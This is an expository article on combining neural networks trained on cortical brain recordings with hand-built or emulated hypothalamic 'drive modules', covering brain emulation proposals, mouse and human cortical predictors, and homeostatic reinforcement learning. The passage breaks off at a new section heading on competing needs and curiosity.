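# Adding hypothalamic and reward modules to cortical models trained on brain recordings

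## What the proposal is and where it came from

A cortical predictor is a neural network trained on recordings of brain activity to predict what the cortex will do next. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, the part people rely on most for perceiving, planning and talking. Neuroscientists have built predictors for patches of the mouse brain, and a group at Stanford University wants to build one for humans. However, cortical recordings leave out most of the brain structures that make an animal want things. One possible remedy is to run the predictor alongside a drive module, a second component that tracks bodily and social needs and turns them into drives, rewards and innate reactions. The two components exchange signals as they run, and together they form a hybrid.

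A network that predicts cortical activity well could forecast how a thirsty person's cortex will respond to a photograph of a glass of water, given the photograph and the last few seconds of recorded activity. The forecast would include whatever thirst adds to the response. But if the network then ran by itself for an hour, it would not get thirstier, because it has no body losing water, no stored quantity drifting from its proper level, and nothing that would count as relief. It might go on producing activity typical of thirst, but only because such activity tends to continue in the recordings. The network has no counterpart to the source of the person's thirst, which is outside the cortex.

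The source is chiefly the hypothalamus, an almond-sized region at the base of the brain. It monitors the state of the body, including hydration, temperature and energy reserves, and pushes each variable back toward its target value, or set point. It works closely with the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heart rate and many reflexes. Some brainstem neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger important for learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, reviews the evidence that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. They fire more when something turns out better than expected, and less when an expected reward fails to come.

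Reward in this sense is a number that measures how good or bad the latest change was, rather than the water itself. Mineault and colleagues point out that water is highly rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being so once that person has had enough. Calculating its reward therefore requires keeping track of the body as well as the outside world.

### Learning and steering

The most useful account of what a cortical model lacks comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their output is more or less useless at birth and becomes useful through experience. The parts that do make up the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the hippocampus (which stores new memories), the striatum (which helps to select actions) and the cerebellum (which coordinates movement). The genome largely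 fixes the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. Mineault and colleagues report Byrnes's rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

The steering subsystem runs the reflexes that an animal needs from its first day, and it trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and more specialised teaching signals. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example that squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their steering subsystems reward different things, although their learning subsystems follow much the same plan. The steering subsystem also processes some sensory input itself. For example, a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus uses innate rules to detect motion, faces and threats, and can set off a reaction before the cortex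 has finished processing the scene.

Even the sympathetic essay in Asterisk describes this theory as "far from validated in its details", and anatomists could dispute where Byrnes draws some of the borders. The broad division is enough here, because a network trained on cortical recordings falls almost entirely on the learning side.

Decades of steering have shaped an adult's cortex, so its activity reflects what that person came to like, fear and avoid. A network trained to predict that activity may well reproduce these tendencies, but doing so does not give it the circuits that produced them. As Mineault and colleagues summarize his view, Byrnes considers the adult learning subsystem too complex to understand directly and wants researchers instead to study the learning algorithm and the signals that trained it. A hybrid would learn its model of the adult cortex from data, whether or not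 researchers understand it, and supply the steering separately.

Researchers will also probably model the cortex first, because it is fairly uniform and a method that works on one patch will probably work on the next. It is also easier to check whether a model solves problems than whether it gets angry at the right times. Researchers could therefore end up with a usable model of the cortex that lacks most of what makes people care about one another.

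### Where the ingredients came from

The oldest part of the proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* requires a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales, and classes anything less as partial brain emulation. An emulation that met this standard would need no drive module, because it would already contain a working hypothalamus. No existing model is close to meeting this standard. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, scientists have basic models covering all the neurons of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, but for mice they have only models of regions, such as a 50,000-neuron column of visual cortex. No existing model has every component that an emulation needs, including hormones and neuroplasticity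 (changes in wiring with activity).

In *WBE and DRL* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people had been choosing between two extremes, emulating a brain neuron by neuron and building artificial general intelligence (AGI) with no brain data at all. Branwen described a middle way, credited to an online commentator called starspawn0, that uses brain recordings as extra training data for an otherwise ordinary neural network. In one version, researchers show a set of images to many people while recording their brain activity. They adjust the network so that its internal activity matches one person's recordings slightly better, then repeat with the next person. The aim is to learn the general algorithm that all these brains share, rather than to emulate any individual.

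In the same essay, Branwen suggests using recorded brain responses as the reward itself for things that people find hard to label, such as moral judgments or feelings of safety. The reading list also includes McDuff and Kapoor's 2018 work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) with internal rewards modelled on the human nervous system. The essay therefore lists both brain-trained networks and body-like rewards, but it doesn't take up the question of drives or suggest combining the two. Branwen also suspected that simpler methods with more data would usually do better than training on brain recordings.

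Branwen later sketched a design with more obvious room for a drive module. It was a response to the patchiness of brain data, which might include single-neuron recordings from one mouse, scalp recordings from another and part of a wiring diagram from a third, with hardly any data for some regions. A single large network trained on this would probably produce nonsense where data were sparse. Branwen therefore proposed dividing the brain into modules and training a network to reproduce the recordings from each region. In practice, this could be one shared network given a label for the region and another for the individual. The modules also pass each other embeddings, which are compact lists of numbers summarising each module's activity, and they train together until their combined activity matches whole-brain measurements such as EEG, the electrical activity picked up at the scalp.

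The design is attractive for a hybrid because researchers can replace learned modules with biologically realistic ones as scans and simulations improve, while the remaining learned modules connect the parts. One replacement could be a simulated hypothalamus, though Branwen does not single out the hypothalamus or discuss what a brain would be like while that module was still a poor guess. To keep the model tractable, the design also approximates two-way connections with time steps. A drive module would depend heavily on that approximation because drives and cortical activity affect each other.

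A post on the discussion forum LessWrong proposed a more direct route, putting implants in people's brains and training a network on the recordings. The method is distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match a "teacher's" internal activity as well as its answers. Here the teacher would be a person, and the student would have modules arranged like the brain's regions. The safety plan was to record kind people, on the theory that near-copies of them would behave kindly. The post acknowledged that some of the brain regions of interest lie beneath others, and that memory and learning change during recording. The first problem weakens the safety argument. If Byrnes is right that kindness grows out of innate social drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, electrodes near the brain's surface would pick up a kind person's habits but miss the drives that sustain them.

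Mineault and colleagues covered both halves of the idea in a single document in 2024. One chapter describes embodied digital twins, models of a brain and body that learn from recorded activity and behaviour. They borrow a definition from Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, in which *x*(*t*) is the state of brain and body at time *t*. A simulation succeeds if, starting from the state at some time *T*₀, it predicts *x*(*t*) at every later time to within an error ε. The state can include neural firing, the levels of chemicals such as dopamine, the position of the limbs, and the wiring that holds memories. A cortical model predicts only part of the neural firing.

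The chapter states that activity predictors "are not sufficient" by themselves, because they ignore the loop in which the brain moves the body, the body changes the world, and the world sends back new sensations. It proposes placing the predictor in a virtual body and environment and training it further there. The missing loop is a real gap, but it differs from the one in the thirst example, because a virtual body could run low on water without anything in the model registering the shortage as bad.

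Mineault and colleagues turn to drives five chapters later, when they ask how to infer the brain's reward functions, the rules that convert its circumstances into reward. They consider tracing the circuits that feed dopamine neurons, working backwards from recorded prediction errors to the rewards behind them, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent is seeking from its behavior. They also describe Byrnes's plan to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in an AGI. That AGI would be designed from scratch, with brain-like learning algorithms and no copied brain data. Its cortex-like part would develop with the installed drives already in place, whereas a cortical predictor would already be mature when its drive module was added.

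The most recent idea behind the proposal is from January 2026. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes training general-purpose AI models, of the kind behind chatbots, on human brain data. Here *B*(*t*) is a person's brain activity over time, *A*(*t*) is their observable actions, and *B*\*(*t*) is the part of the brain activity that a scanner captures. Ordinary training text belongs to *A*(*t*), which is only a projection of *B*(*t*). Donoso hypothesizes that *B*\*(*t*) contains information that never shows up in *A*(*t*), such as how strongly someone felt about an option before choosing it, and that a model could learn from this information.

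Scans are scarce and expensive, so Donoso would use them for a few valuable steps of training. One of the two suggested methods is reinforcement learning from human brain, which uses neural signals as feedback where developers now use people's ratings of a model's answers. This is the closest Donoso comes to a drive module, but the resemblance is limited because a person in a scanner does the valuing during training, and the model has no component that does it afterward. Donoso also treats brain data as a complement to text and images, and explicitly leaves aside models trained on brain data alone.

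The proposal combines Branwen's modular design, the digital twin and search for reward functions from Mineault and colleagues, and Byrnes's idea of installing drives. None of these writers proposes attaching a drive module to a network trained on cortical recordings, and no working system combines the parts. Whether the hybrid would deserve more trust than Byrnes's designed AGI is an open question, and the way it is assembled gives some reason for doubt. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that every gap engineers fill with machine learning weakens the claim that the result is human.

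### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The largest current attempt to build the cortical half began on 2 November 2026. Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and train a model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are paying for it with help from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford has not disclosed the sum.

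The team will use two kinds of scanner that make up for each other's weaknesses. Functional MRI with a 7-tesla magnet tracks blood oxygen to within about a millimetre but is slow. OPM-MEG uses a wearable helmet to sense the magnetic fields of neurons' electrical currents, which it follows millisecond by millisecond but locates less precisely. Recording the same people with both partly addresses the scrappiness that Branwen complained of. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that a model required to match both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, could reach a resolution that rivals electrodes inside the brain. When Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) appeared on 11 November, the project had no participants because the team was still waiting for an ethics board to approve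 recruitment.

The plan has ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new domain of mental function to one integrated model. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The MRI scanner covers the entire brain, including the hypothalamus. But the published description of that round doesn't mention varying how hungry, thirsty or lonely the participants are, and a model can hardly learn the effect of something that never changes in its data. In any case, the project's purpose is medical. Dan Yamins, one of the Stanford scientists behind the idea, told Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, that a digital brain "won't have a personality or anything like that". Yamins expects to show it images, play it sounds and test treatments on it, which would be harder if the model had wants of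 its own.

### The hybrid as a circuit

Designers could add drives to the predictor in two ways. A hand-built drive module uses variables and rules that its designers specify. An emulated drive module copies a real hypothalamus and brainstem, or has its behaviour fitted to measurements of them. Either would need the same five connections to the predictor, the body and the learning process. They are as follows, with thirst as the example.

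1. Body variables → drive module. A simulated body, or a handful of numbers standing in for one, supplies the current level of hydration. The drive module compares it with the set point and finds a shortfall.
2. Drive module → predictor. The shortfall becomes a signal that alters the predictor's activity, so that a glass of water on the table now stands out from everything else there.
3. Predictor → drive module. Signals travel back about what the system perceives and is considering, such as a plan to walk to the kitchen. The drive module has no concept of a kitchen, and in Byrnes's theory learned circuits called thought assessors do the translating.
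4. Reward → learning. When hydration moves back toward the set point, the drive module sends a reward. A plasticity rule, which specifies how connection strengths change with activity and reward, then strengthens whatever led to the drink. A predictor with frozen weights, meaning connection strengths that stay fixed while it runs, would ignore the reward and form no lasting memory of the episode.
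5. Predictor → action. Some of the predictor's activity becomes movement of a real or virtual body, which reaches for the glass and drinks. Hydration rises, and the first connection carries the new value to the drive module.

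## The cortical predictor: what it learns and what it leaves open

Four of the hybrid's five connections run into or out of the cortical predictor, so the hybrid depends heavily on how the predictor works internally. The clearest example of such a predictor is a model of mouse visual cortex, the part of the cortex that processes vision. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice that watched videos with their heads held still and could run on a treadmill.

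### From a video to predicted activity

The model's inputs are the video and a few measurements of the mouse's behaviour. The same frame can land on different parts of the retina as the mouse moves its eyes, so one module uses eye tracking to estimate the image that reached the retina. A much smaller module turns running speed and pupil size into eight numbers that roughly track how active and alert the mouse is.

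Both modules feed into the core, which does most of the work. Its early layers detect patterns in space and time, and its recurrent layers carry information from one moment to the next. The core's output is a stack of 512 feature maps, each showing how strongly some visual feature is present at each point in the mouse's view. All the mice share one core, but every neuron has its own readout, which consists of a position in the visual field and a weight for each of the 512 features:

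*r*ᵢ(*t*) = exp(**h**ᵢ(*t*) · **w**ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ(*t*) is the predicted activity of neuron *i* at time *t*, **h**ᵢ(*t*) is the list of feature values at that neuron's position, **w**ᵢ is the neuron's list of weights, and *b*ᵢ is a constant that sets its baseline. The exponential keeps the prediction above zero, since a neuron can't fire a negative number of times.

Training adjusts all the modules together to make this loss as small as possible:

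*L* = Σ [*r*ᵢ(*t*) − *y*ᵢ(*t*) log *r*ᵢ(*t*)]

The recorded activity is *y*ᵢ(*t*), and the sum runs over all neurons and moments. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard description of random counts such as spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. If the recorded activity is 2, a prediction of 2 gives a loss of about 0.61, while a prediction of 1 gives 1.00 and a prediction of 4 gives about 1.23. The loss is smallest when the prediction equals the recording. The formula uses only the predicted and recorded activity, so the mouse's thirst affects training only if it changed the recorded activity.

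The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from around 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other modules to new mice. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that the neurons' variability allows, so a perfect model would score 1. Models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of video responses from each new mouse to reach a median score above 0.65 across neurons, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

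The core also worked on new kinds of image. After fitting to 16 minutes of natural video, models of new mice scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches, which were not in the training data. This is good evidence that the core learned something general about how mouse visual cortex responds, rather than just memorising particular films.

Wang and colleagues' model doesn't use past neural activity as an input. Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) added it in *OmniMouse*, using recordings of 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. They hid different parts of the data during training so that one network learned to work from any mix of video, behaviour and recent activity. When the network was given one second of activity, its forecasts of the next second had a correlation of 0.25 with the recorded activity, or 0.34 if it also had the video. These scores aren't corrected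 for noise, so they aren't comparable with the 0.65 above. More recordings improved the predictions, but enlarging the network beyond 80 million parameters barely helped. Better predictors will therefore depend mainly on neuroscientists collecting more data.

### Covering more of the brain

A hybrid that plans a trip to the kitchen needs to model more than visual cortex. TRIBE v2, built at Meta, is probably the strongest model that covers many brain regions (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). It predicts functional MRI responses across the human cortex and in eight regions beneath it. Existing AI models first convert a film's pictures, sound and words into embeddings. A transformer then combines the embeddings and predicts the brain's response.

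D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on about 450 hours of functional MRI scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. On the cleanest test data, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice as high as the correlation between a typical participant's own scan and that average. After further training on up to an hour of one person's scans, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model built from scratch. Its scores were two to three times lower beneath the cortex than in it. It can't follow individual spikes, because functional MRI is too slow. D'Ascoli and colleagues consider it a more fundamental limitation that the model treats the brain as a "passive observer" that watches and listens but never acts.

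In mice, researchers can record individual neurons across many brain regions. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) compared models on recordings from 276 regions in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to move a pattern on a screen and earned water for correct choices. The models trained on 126 of the mice and then adapted to the other 13. The best forecaster, NDT-Stitch, explained about 18% of the deviance (a measure of error suited to counts) in the next 200 milliseconds of spiking. A similar network trained on single sessions explained 16%, so pooling data across mice brought only a small gain.

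Spiking is harder to predict in some brain regions than in others. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained seven kinds of network to predict the next 50 milliseconds of spiking from the previous 500. In one network, the average correlation per neuron was 0.175 in motor cortex and 0.168 in the midbrain and brainstem, but only 0.080 in a mixed group that included the limbic areas, which are involved in emotion and motivation. The regions ranked in the same order for all seven networks. This is limited evidence that the areas closest to motivation are the hardest to predict, which would be a problem for a hybrid model. The mixed group had only 459 neurons, and a neuron's firing statistics explained far more of its predictability than its region did.

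### Prediction, perturbation and free running

These scores all measure how well a model predicts held-out recordings. A hybrid must also respond correctly to input from the drive module and keep running on its own output without drifting into activity that no brain would produce. So far, there is strong evidence only that models can predict recordings.

García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain why recordings of an undisturbed brain can't settle how it would respond to a push. Their toy system has a single variable *x*, which tends to settle into one of two stable states:

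rate of change of *x* = −*ax*³ + *cx* + *d* + *bu* + noise

The numbers *a*, *c* and *d* determine where the stable states lie and how hard it is to move between them. The outside push is *u*, and *b* is how strongly the system reacts to it. Without a push, *u* is always zero, so the term *bu* drops out and recordings carry no information about *b*. Two brains could look identical at rest but react very differently to the same hunger signal, and longer recordings at rest wouldn't distinguish them.

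Wang and colleagues' tests on new images show that a model can predict the effect of one kind of intervention, since the experimenters controlled what the mice saw. But the new images reached the brain through the eyes, as the training videos did. A drive signal would arrive by other routes, which the experimenters didn't control.

In free running, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. TRIBE v2 and Wang and colleagues' model predict activity for as long as someone supplies a video, but they don't use their predictions as input. OmniMouse could in principle run on its own forecasts, but Willeke and colleagues tested it on one-second forecasts, and simulating an hour of growing thirst would take 3,600 of those in a row. Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to long runs. García Alanis and colleagues cite work by Hemmer and Durstewitz showing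 that models with similar short-range errors can differ in their long-run behaviour.

The gap exists partly because few groups have aimed to close it. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) observe that neuroscientists have built most of their large models to decode behaviour from neural activity or to classify diagnoses, rather than to generate behaviour. They want models that control a body in an environment, as a hybrid would have to, but this is still a research agenda.

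### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

In 2024, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, showed that a model can match recordings closely and still get the circuit wrong. They simulated two circuits that keep a running total of an input, so they knew the true mechanism in each. Both circuits obey the same equation:

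τ d**z**/d*t* = −**z** + *J***z** + **b***u*

Here **z** is the activity of all the neurons, *J* contains the strengths of the connections between them, *u* is the input, and **b** sets how strongly the input reaches each neuron. The −**z** term makes activity fade at a speed set by τ.

One circuit is a line attractor. Its connections regenerate one pattern of activity exactly as fast as the pattern fades, so the circuit can hold a total indefinitely. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern sets off the next but none sustains itself, so the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end of the chain.

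The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models fit the recorded activity excellently, but both were line attractors, with a slowest pattern that lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, although the real chain had no such pattern. Earlier work had treated a factor of two as a sign of a line attractor. A small model has too few units to form a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only with a pattern that sustains itself.

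Recording for longer wouldn't solve the problem. For simpler networks driven by random noise, Qian and colleagues worked out which connections a fitted model ends up with if it has unlimited data. Leaving out a small correction term, the answer is

*Â* = *PBSP*ᵀ(*PSP*ᵀ)⁻¹

where *B* contains the true connections, *S* describes how the activity of all the neurons varies together, and *P* picks out the neurons that the researchers recorded. If they recorded every neuron, *S* cancels out and the estimate *Â* equals *B*. Otherwise, the influence of the unrecorded neurons stays mixed into the estimate. The damage depends on the circuit. When the true connections were symmetric, as in the line attractor, the fitted models didn't invent attractors, but they could do so for chains and several other networks.

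In a hybrid, such a mistake could show up as soon as the drive module sent a signal. The effect of a brief hunger signal might persist in the predictor long after it would have faded in the real cortex, even though the predictor had matched every recording. The mistake would matter less if the hybrid stayed in states that appear in the recordings, but part of the drive module's purpose is to move it into other states. Qian and colleagues also point out that several groups have used fitted models of this general kind to argue that line attractors store internal drives. An emulated drive module could therefore have the same error.

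*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, a 2026 study of models trained on the current and voltage of a single simulated neuron, argues that even a model that recovers the neuron's hidden states may have the wrong mechanism.

In *State of Brain Emulation*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that, across the field, passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters. They call a model an emulation only if it reproduces a system's internal causes, and a simulation if it need only match the system's outputs. Today's cortical predictors are simulations by this definition. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can copy the writer's style but will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary.

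### What perturbations and wiring diagrams add

Besides recording neurons, researchers can stimulate them and see what happens, or use a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, to rule out models with impossible wiring. There is evidence for both approaches, although the cleanest results come from simulations.

García Alanis and colleagues used 60 versions of their toy system to test whether training on pushes helps. They trained one network on undisturbed behaviour and an identical one on behaviour under pushes. For each of 20 new systems, they froze the network and adjusted only three numbers. With two to five measurements from a new system, the network trained on pushes better predicted how that system would respond. Pushes also drive a system into states that it rarely visits, but varying the push mattered more, cutting the error almost in half compared with covering those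 states alone. However, the networks learned from exact, noise-free values of the system's dynamics. Learning from real brain recordings would be harder because they are noisy and miss most of the neurons.

Researchers are starting to apply the idea to people. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) analyses recordings from electrodes inside the skull, some of which also stimulated the brain. It sets out conditions under which such data determine a model's hidden variables, up to a change of axes. Meeting those conditions would narrow the choice of models considerably, but a designer would still have to find which direction among those variables corresponds to thirst.

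Wiring information also helps models recover the true circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fits models to a simulated zebrafish, whose circuit is known. One model received a list of which connections exist between two groups of neurons, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of strengths, including which connections excite and which inhibit. A model without the list largely missed these connections and reproduced the activity using loops within the receiving group that the true circuit lacks. When the researchers pushed both models into an extreme state, the model with the list closely followed the true circuit, while the other produced false oscillations.

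Neither perturbation data nor connectomes are available for a human cortex on anything like the necessary scale. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. The largest covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, where Wang and colleagues modelled the activity of more than 70,000 neurons. Even when such data exist, the wiring diagram often lacks the molecular details that determine how a connection behaves. The case for using perturbations and connectomes is strong in principle, but they can't yet fix the shortcomings of the predictors that a hybrid would use.

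### Where a drive module could attach

A drive module could read TRIBE v2's output fairly easily. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) gives the model's cortical output as 20,484 points on a standard map of the brain's surface, so a designer can look up the predicted response in a particular region, such as a face-selective area. The predictions are not equally trustworthy in every region because, according to the audit, the model's original evaluation covered areas selective for faces, places, bodies and words, as well as language, but not the finer maps of visual position or sound frequency.

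Sending signals into the model is harder, because its named regions are only outputs. Raising the predicted activity of one region would not affect the others, since no other part of the model uses that number. The signal would have to enter the hidden layers, which have no anatomical labels. When d'Ascoli and colleagues broke the final layer into components, the top five resembled the known hearing, language, motion, vision and default mode networks (the last is typically active when the mind is resting or wandering). None of these components is an obvious place to add a hunger signal.

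In Wang and colleagues' model, a better candidate is the small module that handles running speed and pupil size. It sends its eight numbers to every part of the core's visual map, much as a change in alertness can affect a whole area of cortex. A designer could add hydration as another input, but the core could not be expected to respond correctly to it without further training on animals whose hydration varied. The existing inputs also have a modest effect, since removing the module reduced accuracy by 2.8%.

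Predictors trained on single neurons only partly discover brain regions on their own. In Wang and colleagues' model, a neuron's readout weights identified which of four visual areas it came from with 68% accuracy, against 25% by chance. Results across the whole mouse brain were much weaker. Andre and colleagues tested whether various models' internal descriptions of neurons could be used to identify which of ten broad regions each neuron belonged to. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best activity predictor scored 0.19, while a simple baseline using only the gaps between spikes scored 0.52. A network designed to learn stable descriptions of individual neurons scored 0.65, so the recordings did contain information about regions, but learning to predict activity hadn't organised the model around it.

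Chemical signals would also be a problem for an emulated drive module. Dopamine and similar messengers act on receptors, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that models like TRIBE v2 don't explain how receptors help generate the activity these models predict. A simulated brainstem could calculate how much dopamine to release, but the predictor would have no receptors for it to act on.

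Designers who want named points for attaching other modules will probably have to build them into the predictor from the start. They could constrain the wiring, as in the zebrafish model, or give each region its own module, as Branwen suggested. Otherwise the drive module must send its signals into unlabelled internal variables, and the predictor will need further training to use those signals.

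## Writing the drive module by hand

Unlike the predictor, the drive module need not contain unlabelled variables. Designers who write it by hand choose which needs it tracks, what level of each is healthy and how much reward a change in level brings, and anyone can read those choices in the code. The best-developed method for making these choices is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which began as a theory of animal motivation. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used it to combine models of the hypothalamus with reinforcement learning. The hypothalamic models explained why a hungry animal eats, but not how it learns a complicated route to food. Reinforcement learning could explain how animals learn to do whatever brings reward, but it left the source of the reward unexplained.

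### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory describes the body by a list *H*, which has one value *h*ᵢ for each regulated variable, such as water or temperature. A second list, *H*\*, holds the set points. Drive is a measure of the distance between the two:

*D*(*H*) = (Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

Drive is zero when every variable is at its set point, and it rises as any of them moves away in either direction. The exponents *n* and *m* control how steeply it rises and whether one need affects another. If eating or drinking something changes the body by *K*, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

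*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

A simple example is a body with two variables, water and sodium, each with a set point of 100. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, drive is the sum of the squared deviations.

| Water, sodium | Intake | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90 | 20 water | 1,700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 90, 90 | 20 water | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 100, 100 | 10 salt | 0 | 100 | −100 |
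| 100, 60 | 10 salt | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |

The same drink gives a reward of 1,200 when water is at 60 and zero when it is at 90, because the second drink leaves water as far above the set point as it was below. Salt is mildly bad for a balanced body but very good for one short of sodium, and salt-deprived rats show the same reversal. The designer doesn't need to write a separate rule for any of these cases.

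The formula also makes it pointless to get thirsty on purpose in order to enjoy drinking. A system that drinks its way from 60 to 80 earns 1,200, but it loses 1,200 if it then lets its water fall back to 60. Keramati and Gutkin turned this bookkeeping into a proof. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay, and let *D*₀ be the drive at the start. For any course of action that ends at the set points,

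total discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive afterwards

Since *D*₀ is fixed, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. The proof fails without discounting. If γ = 1, the last term disappears, and a system that stayed thirsty all day and drank in the evening would earn as much reward as one that drank in the morning.

Designers could define reward differently, for instance by penalising the current level of drive at every step. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several definitions in simulated agents and found that defining reward as the change in drive worked best.

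Because the system learns, it can also act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, rats received a warning signal before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal later came without ethanol, the rats' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for falls in drive learned to do the same, unlike a thermostat that reacts only to the present temperature.

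Water takes a while to get from the mouth to the blood, but learning works best when the reward arrives promptly. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain calculates reward from an estimate of *K* based on taste and feel. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. A hand-built drive module would therefore need a way to estimate what each food or drink will do to the body, as well as a list of set points. Its estimates could be wrong, as an animal's seem to be when it seeks out saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

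### A simulated hypothalamus in a robot

Jimenez-Rodriguez and Prescott (2023), in *Motivational modulation of consummatory behaviour and learning in a robot model*, came fairly close to building the kind of drive module a hybrid needs. They wrote a model of the hypothalamus, joined it to an existing model of the hippocampus and striatum, and used the pair to control a simulated MiRo-e, a small animal-like robot. The robot had to find the food in an open arena and keep itself fed.

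One number, *u*, stands for the level of ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger:

τ d*u*/d*t* = α(1 − *u*) − *u* *r*(*t*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the food the robot is getting, and τ and α set how fast *u* changes. Without food, *u* climbs towards 1, and eating brings it down. The hypothalamus model then processes *u* in three layers.

1. The top layer compares ghrelin with a fixed reference. One group of neurons fires faster as ghrelin rises, while another always fires at the same rate. When the first outweighs the second, hunger neurons switch on. Otherwise satiety neurons do. The crossover point serves as the set point.
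2. In the middle layer, hunger activates an "approach" channel and satiety activates an "avoid" channel.
3. The bottom layer contains dopamine neurons and other neurons that normally hold them in check. The approach channel quiets the inhibitory neurons, which releases dopamine, and the avoid channel excites them.

The navigation model has 100 place cells, each most active when the robot is near a particular spot, and 72 action cells, each favouring a direction of travel. Dopamine multiplies the activity of the action cells, so a hungry robot follows a learned direction strongly while a sated one can wander. A second signal, modelled on the chemical messenger acetylcholine, marks the start and end of feeding and determines when the connections from place cells to action cells change. This teaching signal is either on or off, so the robot doesn't use Keramati and Gutkin's graded reward.

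Over 300,000 steps, the robot learned where the food was and kept its ghrelin from reaching the maximum. Its paths converged on the food when it was hungry, improving with time, and it explored elsewhere when it was sated. With learning switched off, it ate only when it happened to cross the food's location, and it was hungry most of the time. The task was easy in some respects, since the robot always had access to its coordinates and had only one bodily need.

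This is good evidence that a drive module can direct a separate model of other brain regions, but the designers also wrote that other model by hand. They trained its connections only on the robot's own experience, not on brain recordings, and its equations already had a term for dopamine, which the cortical predictors lack.

Later work has mostly used simpler drive modules or harder tasks. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) replaces the layers of neurons with a weighted sum of two terms, which imitates how the lateral hypothalamus turns deficits such as low energy or time pressure into motivation. As the sum grows, the agent receives a larger penalty for wasteful behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews systems that learn from homeostatic rewards using camera images and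 continuous control of movement, including some on real robots. The method can therefore handle much richer inputs than a single hormone level.

### Competing needs and curiosity

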